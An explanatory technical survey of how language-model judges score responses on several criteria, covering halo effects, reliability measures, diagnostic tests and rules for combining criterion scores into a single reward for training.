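Scores on different criteria can rise and fall together because good responses tend to be good in several ways. A model that interprets a question correctly is more likely to answer it accurately, cover the main points and explain them clearly. The halo effect produces the same pattern. If a fluent opening gives a rater a good impression of an essay, the rater may give it higher scores for both clarity and accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch trace the evidence for this effect in human raters back to 1920.

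The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose two judges score essays for accuracy and clarity. Each score varies with the essay's general quality, the judge's own impression of the essay (which shifts both of that judge's scores equally), and something specific to the criterion. The table gives the variance from each source.

| | General quality | Judge's impression | Specific to the criterion | Correlation between the scores | Correlation with quality removed |
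|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Judge B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Both judges' scores correlate at 0.75. For judge A the whole correlation comes from real quality, while for judge B most of it comes from the judge's impression. The last column is the residual halo, the correlation that remains between a judge's criterion scores once general quality is removed. For two scores a and c and a measure of general quality q, the partial correlation gives it:

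r_ac·q = (r_ac − r_aq r_cq) / √((1 − r_aq²)(1 − r_cq²))

Judge B's scores each correlate with quality at 0.5, so the result is (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.67.

The measure of quality has to come from outside the judge, because subtracting the average of a judge's two scores from each score always leaves equal and opposite numbers. These correlate at −1 however strong the halo is. Residual halo can also include legitimate overlap between criteria, for example when both cover formatting.

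### Evidence that the scores collapse into one

The best-known evidence comes from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. A judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer on a five-step scale, from much better to much worse. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) also had judges compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores, averaging over four judges. The correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. Factor analysis, a method for finding a smaller number of hidden variables behind a set of scores, reportedly found three behind the five criteria.

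Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) followed up on the same benchmark in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* and found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over four judges. They call this "factor collapse", meaning that supposedly distinct criteria behave almost interchangeably.

These correlations are weak evidence of a halo effect, because the models ranged in general quality from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Even a perfect judge would rate OPT-125M lower than GPT-4 on correctness, completeness and style. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. So the agreement between criteria probably doesn't come mainly from scoring them all in one reply.

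The 2025 study also tested whether the criterion scores explain the judge's overall verdict. The researchers predicted each verdict o from the five scores f_1, …, f_5:

o = β_0 + β_1 f_1 + … + β_5 f_5 + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever predicted better. The table shows the unexplained share of the variance in the verdicts.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
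|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their own criteria. But part of the gap may arise because the judges were prompted to decide for each question how much each criterion should count. A judge might rely on correctness for a calculation and on style for a poem. One equation with fixed weights can't capture that, even if every verdict follows from the scores. Unreadable answers also counted as ties, which affected 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's judgments without reasoning, but that seems too few to account for a gap of around 90%.

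How much the unexplained variance matters depends on how developers use the judge. If they calculate the overall score from the criterion scores with a formula, the judge gives no separate overall verdict that could be inconsistent with them, but the formula can't add information that the criterion scores lack.

### Measuring the halo directly

The most careful measurement so far is Sunkavalli's audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026). He registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five official competencies. Each judge scored every essay three times.

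Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. He subtracted the predictions from the actual scores and correlated the residuals for each of the ten pairs of competencies. A judge's residual halo is the average of its ten correlations. The mean over the twelve judges was 0.264, but the judges differed widely, as these five examples show.

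| Judge | Residual halo | Correlation with human total |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite agree with the human totals about equally well, but Nova 2 Lite has more than three times the residual halo. A developer who compared them only on that agreement would miss the difference.

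Whether judges have a stronger halo than people is still unclear. The planned comparison used trained raters of English essays, whose residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on another. By that standard, the judges seemed worse than people. But the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria, so Sunkavalli had eleven judges score the English essays too and fitted one model to the judges and the human raters together. This reversed the result:

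| English essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' scores hadn't changed, but their residual halo had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, probably because the estimate of each essay's quality now came mostly from the eleven judges. If both human raters think more highly of an essay than the judges do, all their scores lie above the estimate, and the model counts this shared opinion as halo. A model fitted to the human raters alone would count the same opinion as quality. Residual halo is therefore comparable only between raters who scored the same material and were included in the same model. Sunkavalli treats the comparison with human raters as unresolved, partly because he added the second test after seeing the first result.

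Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test with six inexpensive judges and 125 essays, and five of the six judges improved. Rao and Callison-Burch found no general gain in accuracy from separate calls, so the main benefit of separate calls may be more distinct scores. Sunkavalli limited the judges' replies to 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring, so judges that write long critiques could behave differently.

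### Separate scores can still be the wrong ones

Some judges seem to separate criteria about as sharply as experts do. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Two judges with about 27 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored each criterion in its own prompt. For the experts, the crowd workers and each judge, the researchers measured how closely scores on one criterion matched scores on another. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

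| Source | Mean alpha between criteria | Mean size of alpha, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The crowd workers came close to giving one general score four times, while the judges look much more like the experts. But alpha is a questionable measure of separateness because it also falls when one criterion gets higher scores than another. Suppose three summaries get 1, 2 and 3 for coherence and 3, 4 and 5 for fluency. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the version of alpha used in the study is −0.05. The experts gave most summaries top marks for fluency and tended to score coherence lower, which lowers alpha even if the two scores are related. By contrast, the crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion.

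The judges also grouped the criteria differently from the experts. The experts' scores for consistency and fluency had an alpha of 0.43, compared with −0.42 for Gemma 3's. Gemma 3's highest alpha was 0.53, between coherence and fluency, compared with −0.17 for the experts.

Harsh fluency scores probably explain much of this difference. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma 3 matched the experts' score for only 13%. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their instructions to penalize formatting problems contributed, because the summaries were all in lowercase. A fluency score that mostly reflects missing capitals may be distinct from the other scores, but it doesn't measure what the experts meant by fluency.

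The judges' internal representations contained better information than their scores. Haldar and colleagues looked for internal features that were active more often on either the summaries the experts had rated highly or those they had rated poorly. For the same criterion, the features found in two halves of the data overlapped by 0.86 for Gemma 3 and 0.83 for Qwen 3.5, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 for different criteria. Haldar and colleagues selected the features using the experts' ratings, so the results show that the information is present but not that the judges use it. Probes trained on these features agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases. For Gemma 3's fluency scores, alpha rose from −0.42 to 0.56.

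### Some criteria are harder to score reliably

Even a distinct score is of little use if it changes when someone rewords the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. They analyzed the scores with an item-response model, a type of model that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that a judge gives a response a score of at least k is

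P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, β_k is the quality at which a score of at least k becomes more likely than not, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes quality. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β_k, but θ is the same for all four. Reliability is the share of variance in the estimates of θ that reflects differences between responses:

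ρ = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty)

The table shows the results for responses from HelpSteer2.

| Criterion | Reliability, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.64–0.86 |
| Correctness | 0.54–0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.40–0.68 |
| Complexity | 0.77–0.89 |
| Verbosity | 0.74–0.87 |

All seven judges reached 0.7, a common minimum in psychological testing, for complexity, but none did for coherence. HelpSteer2's human annotators had agreed no better on complexity than on coherence, so a judge can score a criterion consistently even where people disagree about it.

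The lowest figures in the study, 0.34 to 0.53, were for whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, which the judges answered with yes or no. Changing the rating scale for the naturalness of replies from three levels to five raised the reliability of the scores from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

### Reliability is not the judge's skill

Choi and colleagues interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose the average uncertainty is 0.2. If the estimates of quality have a variance of 0.8, the reliability is 0.8. If the same judge scores more similar responses, and the variance is 0.2, the reliability is only 0.5. HelpSteer2's responses differ little in coherence, which may explain much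 of that criterion's low reliability.

Zhu demonstrated the problem with a related measure, KR-20, which is high when a response that passes one item on a checklist tends to pass the others. For K items whose verdicts have an average correlation of r, it is roughly

Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r)

He constructed short science answers with ten-item checklists, so the correct verdict on every item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 answers had a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the correct verdicts had one of 0.5231, so even a perfect judge would have received a mediocre score. In simulations of a judge that was wrong on 4.72% of items, as Haiku was, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

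**A halo effect can also raise this kind of coefficient** when a judge scores several criteria. With ten items and an average correlation of 0.098, as in Zhu's data, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.52. If a judge's general impression raised the correlation to 0.3, the coefficient would be 0.81, and a worse judge would appear more reliable. Zhu makes a similar point about Feuer and colleagues' 2025 study, which compares judges by how consistently they score each criterion across questions. All the judges scored the same benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer, but repeated errors can still raise a judge's consistency.

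*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also treats reliability as a property of a benchmark and its judges together. When it compared only ten leading models, differences between the models accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the score variance on three of four question sets.

Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels, and reporting the judge's error rates. Haiku credited 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors. A developer can use these figures to see which way the judge errs and which items to rewrite.

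### Tests a builder can run

**Edits that damage one quality.** The builder damages one quality of a response and checks which scores fall. In ProbeRM's version of this test, every head's score changed most when clarity was damaged, so the builder should check all the scores, not only the one expected to fall.

The test also needs harmless edits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording. Others made a claim broader, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or more forceful, for example by removing a "may". Human annotators confirmed which edits should change the verdict. The researchers measured two shares:

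S = share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged

R = share of meaningful edits that change it

A judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S and an R of 0, so neither figure is enough alone. With the judges' thresholds set so that S was at least 0.90, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319. The judges ignored nearly all the harmless edits but also missed about two thirds of the meaningful ones. They noticed edits that made a claim broader 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it more forceful.

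Chen and colleagues point out that whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion. Making the tone more casual, for example, should change a tone score but not an accuracy score. Someone building a judge with five criteria can therefore use each edit twice, to measure R for the criterion it targets and S for the other four.

The edits should be about equally serious, which is hard to arrange. Feuer and colleagues (2024) found that changing one important fact in each response lowered a model's benchmark score by 13%, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. They take this as evidence that judges give too much weight to style. But the sarcastic rewrite changed much more of each response, so part of the difference may come from the size of the edits.

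To avoid artificial edits, builders can collect pairs of real responses that people rated equally on every criterion except one. If the responses differ only in accuracy, the more accurate one should get the higher accuracy score in most pairs and the higher clarity score in about half. If it gets the higher clarity score in 78% of pairs, that score isn't measuring clarity alone. With 200 pairs, the standard error of that percentage is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

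Such pairs are scarce when criteria are closely related, as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2. The human ratings can have a halo too. Having different people rate different criteria prevents one person's impression from affecting all of a response's ratings.

**Partial correlations.** A builder who has human ratings for each criterion can check whether a score adds anything to the others. Suppose the judge's clarity score correlates at 0.6 with human clarity ratings and at 0.8 with the judge's own accuracy score. If the accuracy score correlates with human clarity ratings at 0.55, the partial correlation between the clarity score and those ratings is

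(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.55) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.55²)) ≈ 0.32

The clarity score therefore contains some information about clarity that the accuracy score lacks. If the accuracy score correlated with human clarity ratings at 0.75, the result would be 0 and the clarity score would add nothing. The developer could then drop the clarity score or rewrite its criterion, because averaging it with the accuracy score would mostly count the same information twice.

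## How do fixed rules turn several scores into one?

A fixed rule is a formula that developers choose in advance and apply to every response, unlike ArmoRM's gating network, which learns its weights. Fixed rules differ mainly in how much a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

### Five common rules

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and safety. Answer A gets 5, 5 and 1, and answer B gets 3, 4 and 3.

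| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (s_1 + s_2 + s_3)/3 | 3.67 | 3.33 | A |
| Weighted sum | 0.25s_1 + 0.25s_2 + 0.5s_3 | 3.00 | 3.25 | B |
| Geometric mean | (s_1 × s_2 × s_3)^(1/3) | 2.92 | 3.30 | B |
| Minimum | lowest of the three | 1 | 3 | B |
| Pass/fail gate | mean, if safety is at least 3 | fails | 3.33 | B |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one criterion makes up for a point lost on any other. A's two perfect scores outweigh its safety score of 1, so the unsafe answer wins.

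A weighted sum changes how much of a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. With the weights in the table, one point of safety counts as much as two points of accuracy. If accuracy and completeness share the remaining weight equally, B wins whenever the weight on safety is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With a weight above 0.8, no gain on the other two criteria could make up for losing a whole point of safety. But a weight that high also magnifies the judge's errors in scoring safety. At 0.8, an error of 0.2 points in the safety score counts as much as a difference of 0.8 points on each of the other two criteria.

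Some balanced answers can't win under any weights. Suppose three answers score (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2.9, 2.9) on two criteria. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the third answer always gets 2.9, while at least one of the others gets 3 or more.

The geometric mean depends on ratios. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, so a one-point change matters more at the bottom of the scale. Raising A's safety score from 1 to 2 would lift its geometric mean from 2.92 to 3.68 and put it ahead of B. The result also depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 4, a single 0 makes the overall score 0. On a scale from 6 to 10, A's original scores would become 10, 10 and 6, B's would become 8, 9 and 8, and A would win by 8.43 to 8.32.

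Taking the minimum prevents a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another, but it ignores everything except the lowest score, so (5, 5, 3) ties with (3, 3, 3). It also tends to select scores that the judge set too low by mistake. Suppose an answer deserves a 4 on every criterion, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of the scores is still 4 on average, but the minimum averages about 3.6 with three criteria and 3.2 with ten. Adding criteria therefore lowers the minimum even if the answers are equally good.

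Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, treat the means and the minimum as one family:

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_K^p)/K)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. In the example, the winner changes from A to B just below p = 0.5.

A softer alternative to the minimum gives low scores more weight without ignoring the rest. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts each score to a value r between 0 and 1 and weights it in proportion to e^(1 − r). A's scores become 1, 1 and 0, and safety, which scored 0, gets 58% of the weight. A's overall score is 0.42 and B's is 0.57, whereas their plain means are 0.67 and 0.58. The effect is limited because the worst possible score gets only 2.7 times the weight of a perfect one.

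A pass/fail gate rejects any response that scores below a threshold on a criterion and applies another rule to the rest. High scores on other criteria can't make up for a score below the threshold, but above it, scores can offset each other freely. The drawback is that a small difference in score can decide whether a response is rejected. With a safety threshold of 3, a response that scores 2.9 fails and one that scores 3 passes, even if the judge can't reliably tell the two apart.

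Medical benchmarks differ in how many checks a system must pass to get credit. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed* (2026), counts a case as a success only if the system passes every checkpoint. A system that passes each of ten checkpoints 90% of the time, independently, would pass all ten only 35% of the time. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 30 criteria per case and uses a threshold of 10 to deny credit to responses that meet too few. A response can meet a threshold that only counts criteria and still fail the most important one.

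### Stated weights and effective weights

Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, as Fan and colleagues showed for yes-or-no criteria. If nearly every response gets the same clarity score, clarity can't affect the ranking much, whatever its weight.

For a weighted sum S, the influence of criterion k can be measured as its share of the variance:

share_k = w_k × Cov(s_k, S) / Var(S)

Here Var(S) is the variance of the overall score, and Cov(s_k, S) is the covariance, which measures how strongly the criterion score and the overall score vary together. The shares add up to 1.

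In HelpSteer2's human ratings, for example, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1.27 and coherence has one of 0.65. Their correlation is 0.498, so their covariance is 0.498 × 1.27 × 0.65 ≈ 0.41. If each has a weight of 1, the variance of the sum is 1.61 + 0.42 + 2 × 0.41 ≈ 2.86. Helpfulness accounts for (1.61 + 0.41)/2.86, or about 71%, of that variance, and coherence accounts for about 29%.

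Standardizing removes this difference. It subtracts each criterion's average from its scores and divides the result by the criterion's standard deviation, so every criterion has a standard deviation of 1 and both shares become 50%. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the ranking, so standardizing has the same effect on it as dividing each weight w_k by σ_k, that criterion's standard deviation. One point of coherence now counts as much as 1.27/0.65, or nearly two, points of helpfulness. A response that is one point more coherent than another but one point less helpful ties with it on the raw scores and wins after standardizing.

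Whether standardizing is an improvement depends on why the scores vary so little. Here, it gives more influence to coherence, one of HelpSteer2's noisiest criteria.

Standardizing also doesn't correct for overlap between criteria. Suppose accuracy and completeness have a correlation of 0.9, safety is uncorrelated with both, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. With equal weights, accuracy and completeness each account for about 40% of the variance in the combined score, and safety accounts for 21%. Accuracy and completeness together have nearly four times the influence of safety, even though they measure almost the same thing.

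A criterion can account for a small share of the variance even when its weight is high enough. If only one response in 100 fails a safety check, safety accounts for little of the variance, but the failing response still loses all its safety points. The shares also depend on which responses a developer compares. For best-of-n sampling, the relevant variance is among responses to the same prompt, which can be much smaller than the variance across the dataset.

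### The choice of scale

Tong and colleagues caution that converting criterion scores to a common range doesn't make them mean the same thing. The judge may also grade differently depending on the scale in its instructions.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales, then converted the scores to a 0–100 range. The table shows the average scores on Arena-Hard and on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions.

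| Scale in the prompt | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 |

Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of the scores on the other 12 scales differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 scale. On a slightly larger set of benchmarks, the judge was less consistent on tasks that required judging quality (19.9%) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

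Much of the worst inconsistency came from the judge's tendency to give round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That converts to 80 out of 100, although its most common score on the scale from 0 to 5 was the maximum. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of large differences from 64.8% to 3.2% on a mathematics benchmark, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard.

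Results on Arena-Hard differed by 4 points between two ordinary scales, 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, so the effect isn't limited to scales few developers would choose, such as 6.2 to 7.2. Kim and colleagues tested single overall scores, so it is unclear whether grading against detailed criteria is equally sensitive to the scale. A reasonable precaution is to use the same familiar scale for every criterion and describe what earns the top score.

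### Weights found by search

A plain mean would be a poor way to combine the five scores from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 judges because it would reward long-winded answers. One of the scores is verbosity, which the annotation guidelines rate from 0 for succinct to 4 for wordy. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, Wang and colleagues instead used the weights in the first row of this table.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Plain mean | Weighted sum |
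|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 | – | – |
| Response C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 6.05 |
| Response D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 6.30 |

C wins under a plain mean but loses under these weights, because its extra point of complexity adds 0.55 while its two extra points of verbosity subtract 0.8.

Helpfulness and correctness also dominate the combined score more than their weights suggest. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the human ratings gives about 0.83 for helpfulness, 1.02 for correctness, 0.29 for coherence, 0.38 for complexity and 0.30 for verbosity. Because helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8. These figures are only a rough guide, since the judge's own scores may vary less than the human ratings.

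Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, then reported the judge's accuracy on the same benchmark, 88.8%. That figure is a somewhat optimistic estimate of its accuracy on new data. The inflation is probably small, because only five weights were fitted to 2,985 comparisons. But the weights may suit RewardBench's mix of chat, safety and reasoning questions better than other uses.

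Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used a different rule when the judge's scores served as training rewards. They kept the weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropped complexity and verbosity. Under that rule, C and D both score 6.15. C can therefore rank above D, below it or equal to it, depending on which of three plausible rules a developer picks.

### Points set by experts

Instead of searching for weights, developers can ask experts to set them. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians developed, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Each criterion is a yes-or-no question worth between −10 and 10 points, and negative points penalize things a response shouldn't do. The score is

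score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a question has four criteria. A response earns 7 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking about other medicines and 3 for explaining the symptoms, and it loses 8 points for recommending a dangerous dose. The table shows the scores of three responses.

| Response | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough but dangerous | 7, 5, 3 and −8 | 7/15 ≈ 0.47 |
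| Brief and safe | 7 | 7/15 ≈ 0.47 |
| Poor and dangerous | 3 and −8 | −5/15 ≈ −0.33 |

The first two responses tie because the score is still a weighted sum, so good content can make up for a dangerous mistake. The effect of a penalty also varies between questions, since eight points is 53% of the positive points here but would be 20% on a question with 40.

Experts can make a penalty large enough to prevent some of these exchanges. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarizing clinical evidence, subtracts 6 points for a fabricated citation, more than the 5 points for getting both the direction and the estimate of a treatment's effect right. Each question has 10 to 12 positive points, so one fabricated citation cancels at least half of them. By contrast, the grading instructions in *CLR-voyance* (2026) give example scores of −5 for naming the wrong medication and +7 for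 mentioning a precaution, so a response that did both would gain 2 points.

Scoring rules also differ in when they raise negative scores to zero. HealthBench lets individual responses score below zero and raises only the final average to zero if it is negative, while *EvidenceAgentBench* and *CLR-voyance* raise each negative score to zero. If one response scores 1 and another scores −0.33, the average is 0.33 under HealthBench's method and 0.5 under the other. Raising each negative score to zero also gives a useless response and a harmful one the same score, so training on these scores would not favor the useless response over the harmful one.

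HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, also adjusts each response's score for length before averaging, as *InclusionMed* describes.

### Training on a sum of logarithms

A language model trained on the overall score learns to give up points on one criterion to gain them on another wherever the rule allows it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) looked for a rule that would reward a response only if it was good on every criterion. They assumed a separate Bradley–Terry judge for each criterion.

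Their rule compares each score r_k with the score r_k^ref of a reference response to the same prompt:

S = log σ(r_1 − r_1^ref) + … + log σ(r_K − r_K^ref)

Here σ(r_k − r_k^ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference on criterion k. S is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. If the judgments are independent, that product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every criterion. S ranks responses in the same order as the geometric mean of the probabilities.

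Suppose one response beats the reference with a probability of 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it with a probability of 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Relative to the reference, the raw scores add up to 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 for the first response and −0.2 + 4.6 = 4.4 for the second, so the two tie. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the more balanced response scores about 1.8 times as high.

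The logarithm also reduces the reward for improving a score that is already high. Suppose one response has a 0.99 probability of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 probability. Training on the raw score can make the second response ten times as likely relative to the first. With the transformed score, the factor is only 1.01. This should limit reward hacking, because judges are unlikely to measure such small differences reliably.

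Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. They counted a response as a win if it beat the original model's median response on both criteria. The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of up to 191 responses. The second result suggests that the transformation itself helps, because picking from existing responses leaves less room for reward hacking than training does. But this definition of a win closely matches what the transformed sum optimizes, and a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, rather than people, judged the responses.

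The rule has no explicit weights, but the reference scores act much like them. With a lower reference for helpfulness, responses reach the flat part of the curve sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. Poorly chosen references can make results worse than training on the raw scores, as a reference of zero for every prompt did on the helpfulness task. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for a judge with a strong halo effect.

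### Normalizing each criterion first

*Decomposer* (2026) points out that if developers add up the criterion scores before GRPO normalizes them within a group of responses, the criteria with the largest variance can dominate the result. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that different combinations of rewards can also produce the same training signal.

Suppose a model writes two responses per group, and each response can earn two 1-point rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO normalizes them to the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, even though the better response in the second group earned both rewards.

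GDPO normalizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then normalizes the sum over the whole training batch. Before that last step, the first group still gets −0.71 and 0.71, but the second gets −1.41 and 1.41. In tool-use tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates the two groups, but the models trained that way never learned the format.

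Separate normalization is a form of standardizing, and it still lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. If answers A and B from the earlier example are the only two in a group, each criterion contributes 0.71 to whichever answer scores higher. A scores higher on accuracy and completeness, so it gets a positive advantage despite its lower safety score. Even a difference of 0.1 points would count as much as a difference of 4, which could be a problem when judge scores are noisy. Liu and colleagues didn't test noisy judge scores, and their rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether an answer was correct or short enough.

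They also found that weights had less effect than developers might expect. In a test on mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model could earn one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

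A gated rule, which let a response earn the length reward only if its answer was correct, worked better. The table shows the results on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
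| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, the model lost some accuracy in keeping its answers short. With the gate and GDPO, it became more accurate than before training and still kept most answers within the limit. On four other mathematics tests, the gain over ungated GDPO was much smaller, from −0.4 to +1.9 points. After Liu and colleagues added the gate, changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect.

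### Selecting by the weakest score

Tu and colleagues' method, MINT, chooses training examples by the minimum, which is the lower of a reply's two scores. For each turn of a conversation, a language model writes eight replies, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1 on practical help and emotional warmth. The reply with the highest minimum becomes the preferred example, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected example. The sum of the two scores breaks ties. The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

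On 406 turns from emotional-support conversations, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.72 for practical help and from 0.47 to 0.71 for warmth. The lower of the two scores on each turn rose from an average of 0.37 to 0.64, and the average gap between them fell from 0.26 to 0.16. In a second test, on price negotiations, the lower score rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

These results don't show that the minimum is better than a sum. Choosing the best and worst of eight replies by almost any sensible rule could have raised both scores, and the study didn't include a run that selected replies by their sum. The same judge chose the training examples and graded the results, so the model may have learned that judge's particular preferences. The minimum also doesn't measure balance, although Tu and colleagues describe the rejected reply as the most lopsided one. A reply that scores 0.2 on both criteria has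 a lower minimum than one that scores 0.9 and 0.3.

The benefit also depended on the starting model. MINT began with a model fine-tuned on human support conversations, and that model's replies became short and cold as conversations went on. Over ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, the fine-tuned model's weaker score averaged 0.147, and MINT raised this to 0.292. The original model, before any fine-tuning, averaged 0.315, so in these longer conversations MINT may mostly have repaired damage from the earlier training.

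## Can the weights be learned from human preferences?

Developers who choose the weights in advance rely on their own view of what matters. If they have records of which responses people preferred, they can instead look for the weights that best predict those choices.

### Fitting weights to choices

The method puts a weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has the overall score w_1 s_1^A + … + w_K s_K^A, and B's is calculated in the same way, the probability that people prefer A depends only on the differences between their criterion scores:

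P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_1 d_1 + … + w_K d_K), where d_k = s_k^A − s_k^B

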